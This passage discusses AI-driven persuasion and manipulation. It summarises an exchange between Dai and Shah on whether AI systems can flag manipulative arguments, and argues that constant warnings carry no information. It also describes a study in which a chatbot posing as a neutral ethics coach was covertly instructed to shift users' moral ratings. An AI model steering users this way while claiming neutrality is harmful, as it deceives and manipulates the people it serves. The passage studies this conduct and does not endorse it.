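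Dai thought that unless an AI can distinguish well-intentioned philosophy from philosophy optimised to persuade, incautious people will read philosophical messages and be corrupted, while cautious people will discard them and lose the chance to discuss philosophy with anyone else. Shah hoped that AI systems could tell the difference, or could at least present persuasive counterarguments. Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to do this, since an honest argument may also be very persuasive. Dai added that if everyone's AI answered each argument with a superhumanly persuasive reply, people would be afraid to send their friends any arguments.

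Manipulative questions can be hard to tell from legitimate ones. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated the immorality of an event from 1 to 9 and then discussed it with a chatbot. Its instructions were to act as an empathetic ethics coach with a neutral position, but also to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5 within five minutes, without stating the direction. To raise a rating, it was to bring up matters such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences without judging the user, through comparisons and through questions that a conscientious teacher might also ask.

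The lasting changes named in the title would be more worrying than the shifts in policy views that Hackenburg and colleagues found had mostly faded at follow-up. But the chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something twice. Measuring the effect therefore requires comparing these people with others who had a conversation without persuasion.

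Shah then suggested how an AI could help even if it can't tell whether someone optimised an argument to persuade. If it knows of persuasive counterarguments that the message leaves out, it can warn the person that the message looks one-sided. Or it can tell her that a different message would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read this one. If the AI knew of no counterarguments and found the message persuasive itself, she would be in trouble, but Shah saw no reason to expect that.

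Dai's rejoinder was that bad counterarguments can persuade people too. For almost any argument, honest or not, a capable AI will know of a persuasive case on the other side, so it will always give the warning. The usefulness of a warning depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{manipulative argument})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{honest argument})}$$

If the AI warns every time, the ratio is 1, and she learns nothing about the message from the warning. She also can't safely read the counterarguments to find out, because her own AI selected them for how persuasive they are. Dai concluded that the warning would not really help, and would do harm if an incautious user read the counterarguments and was persuaded by them.
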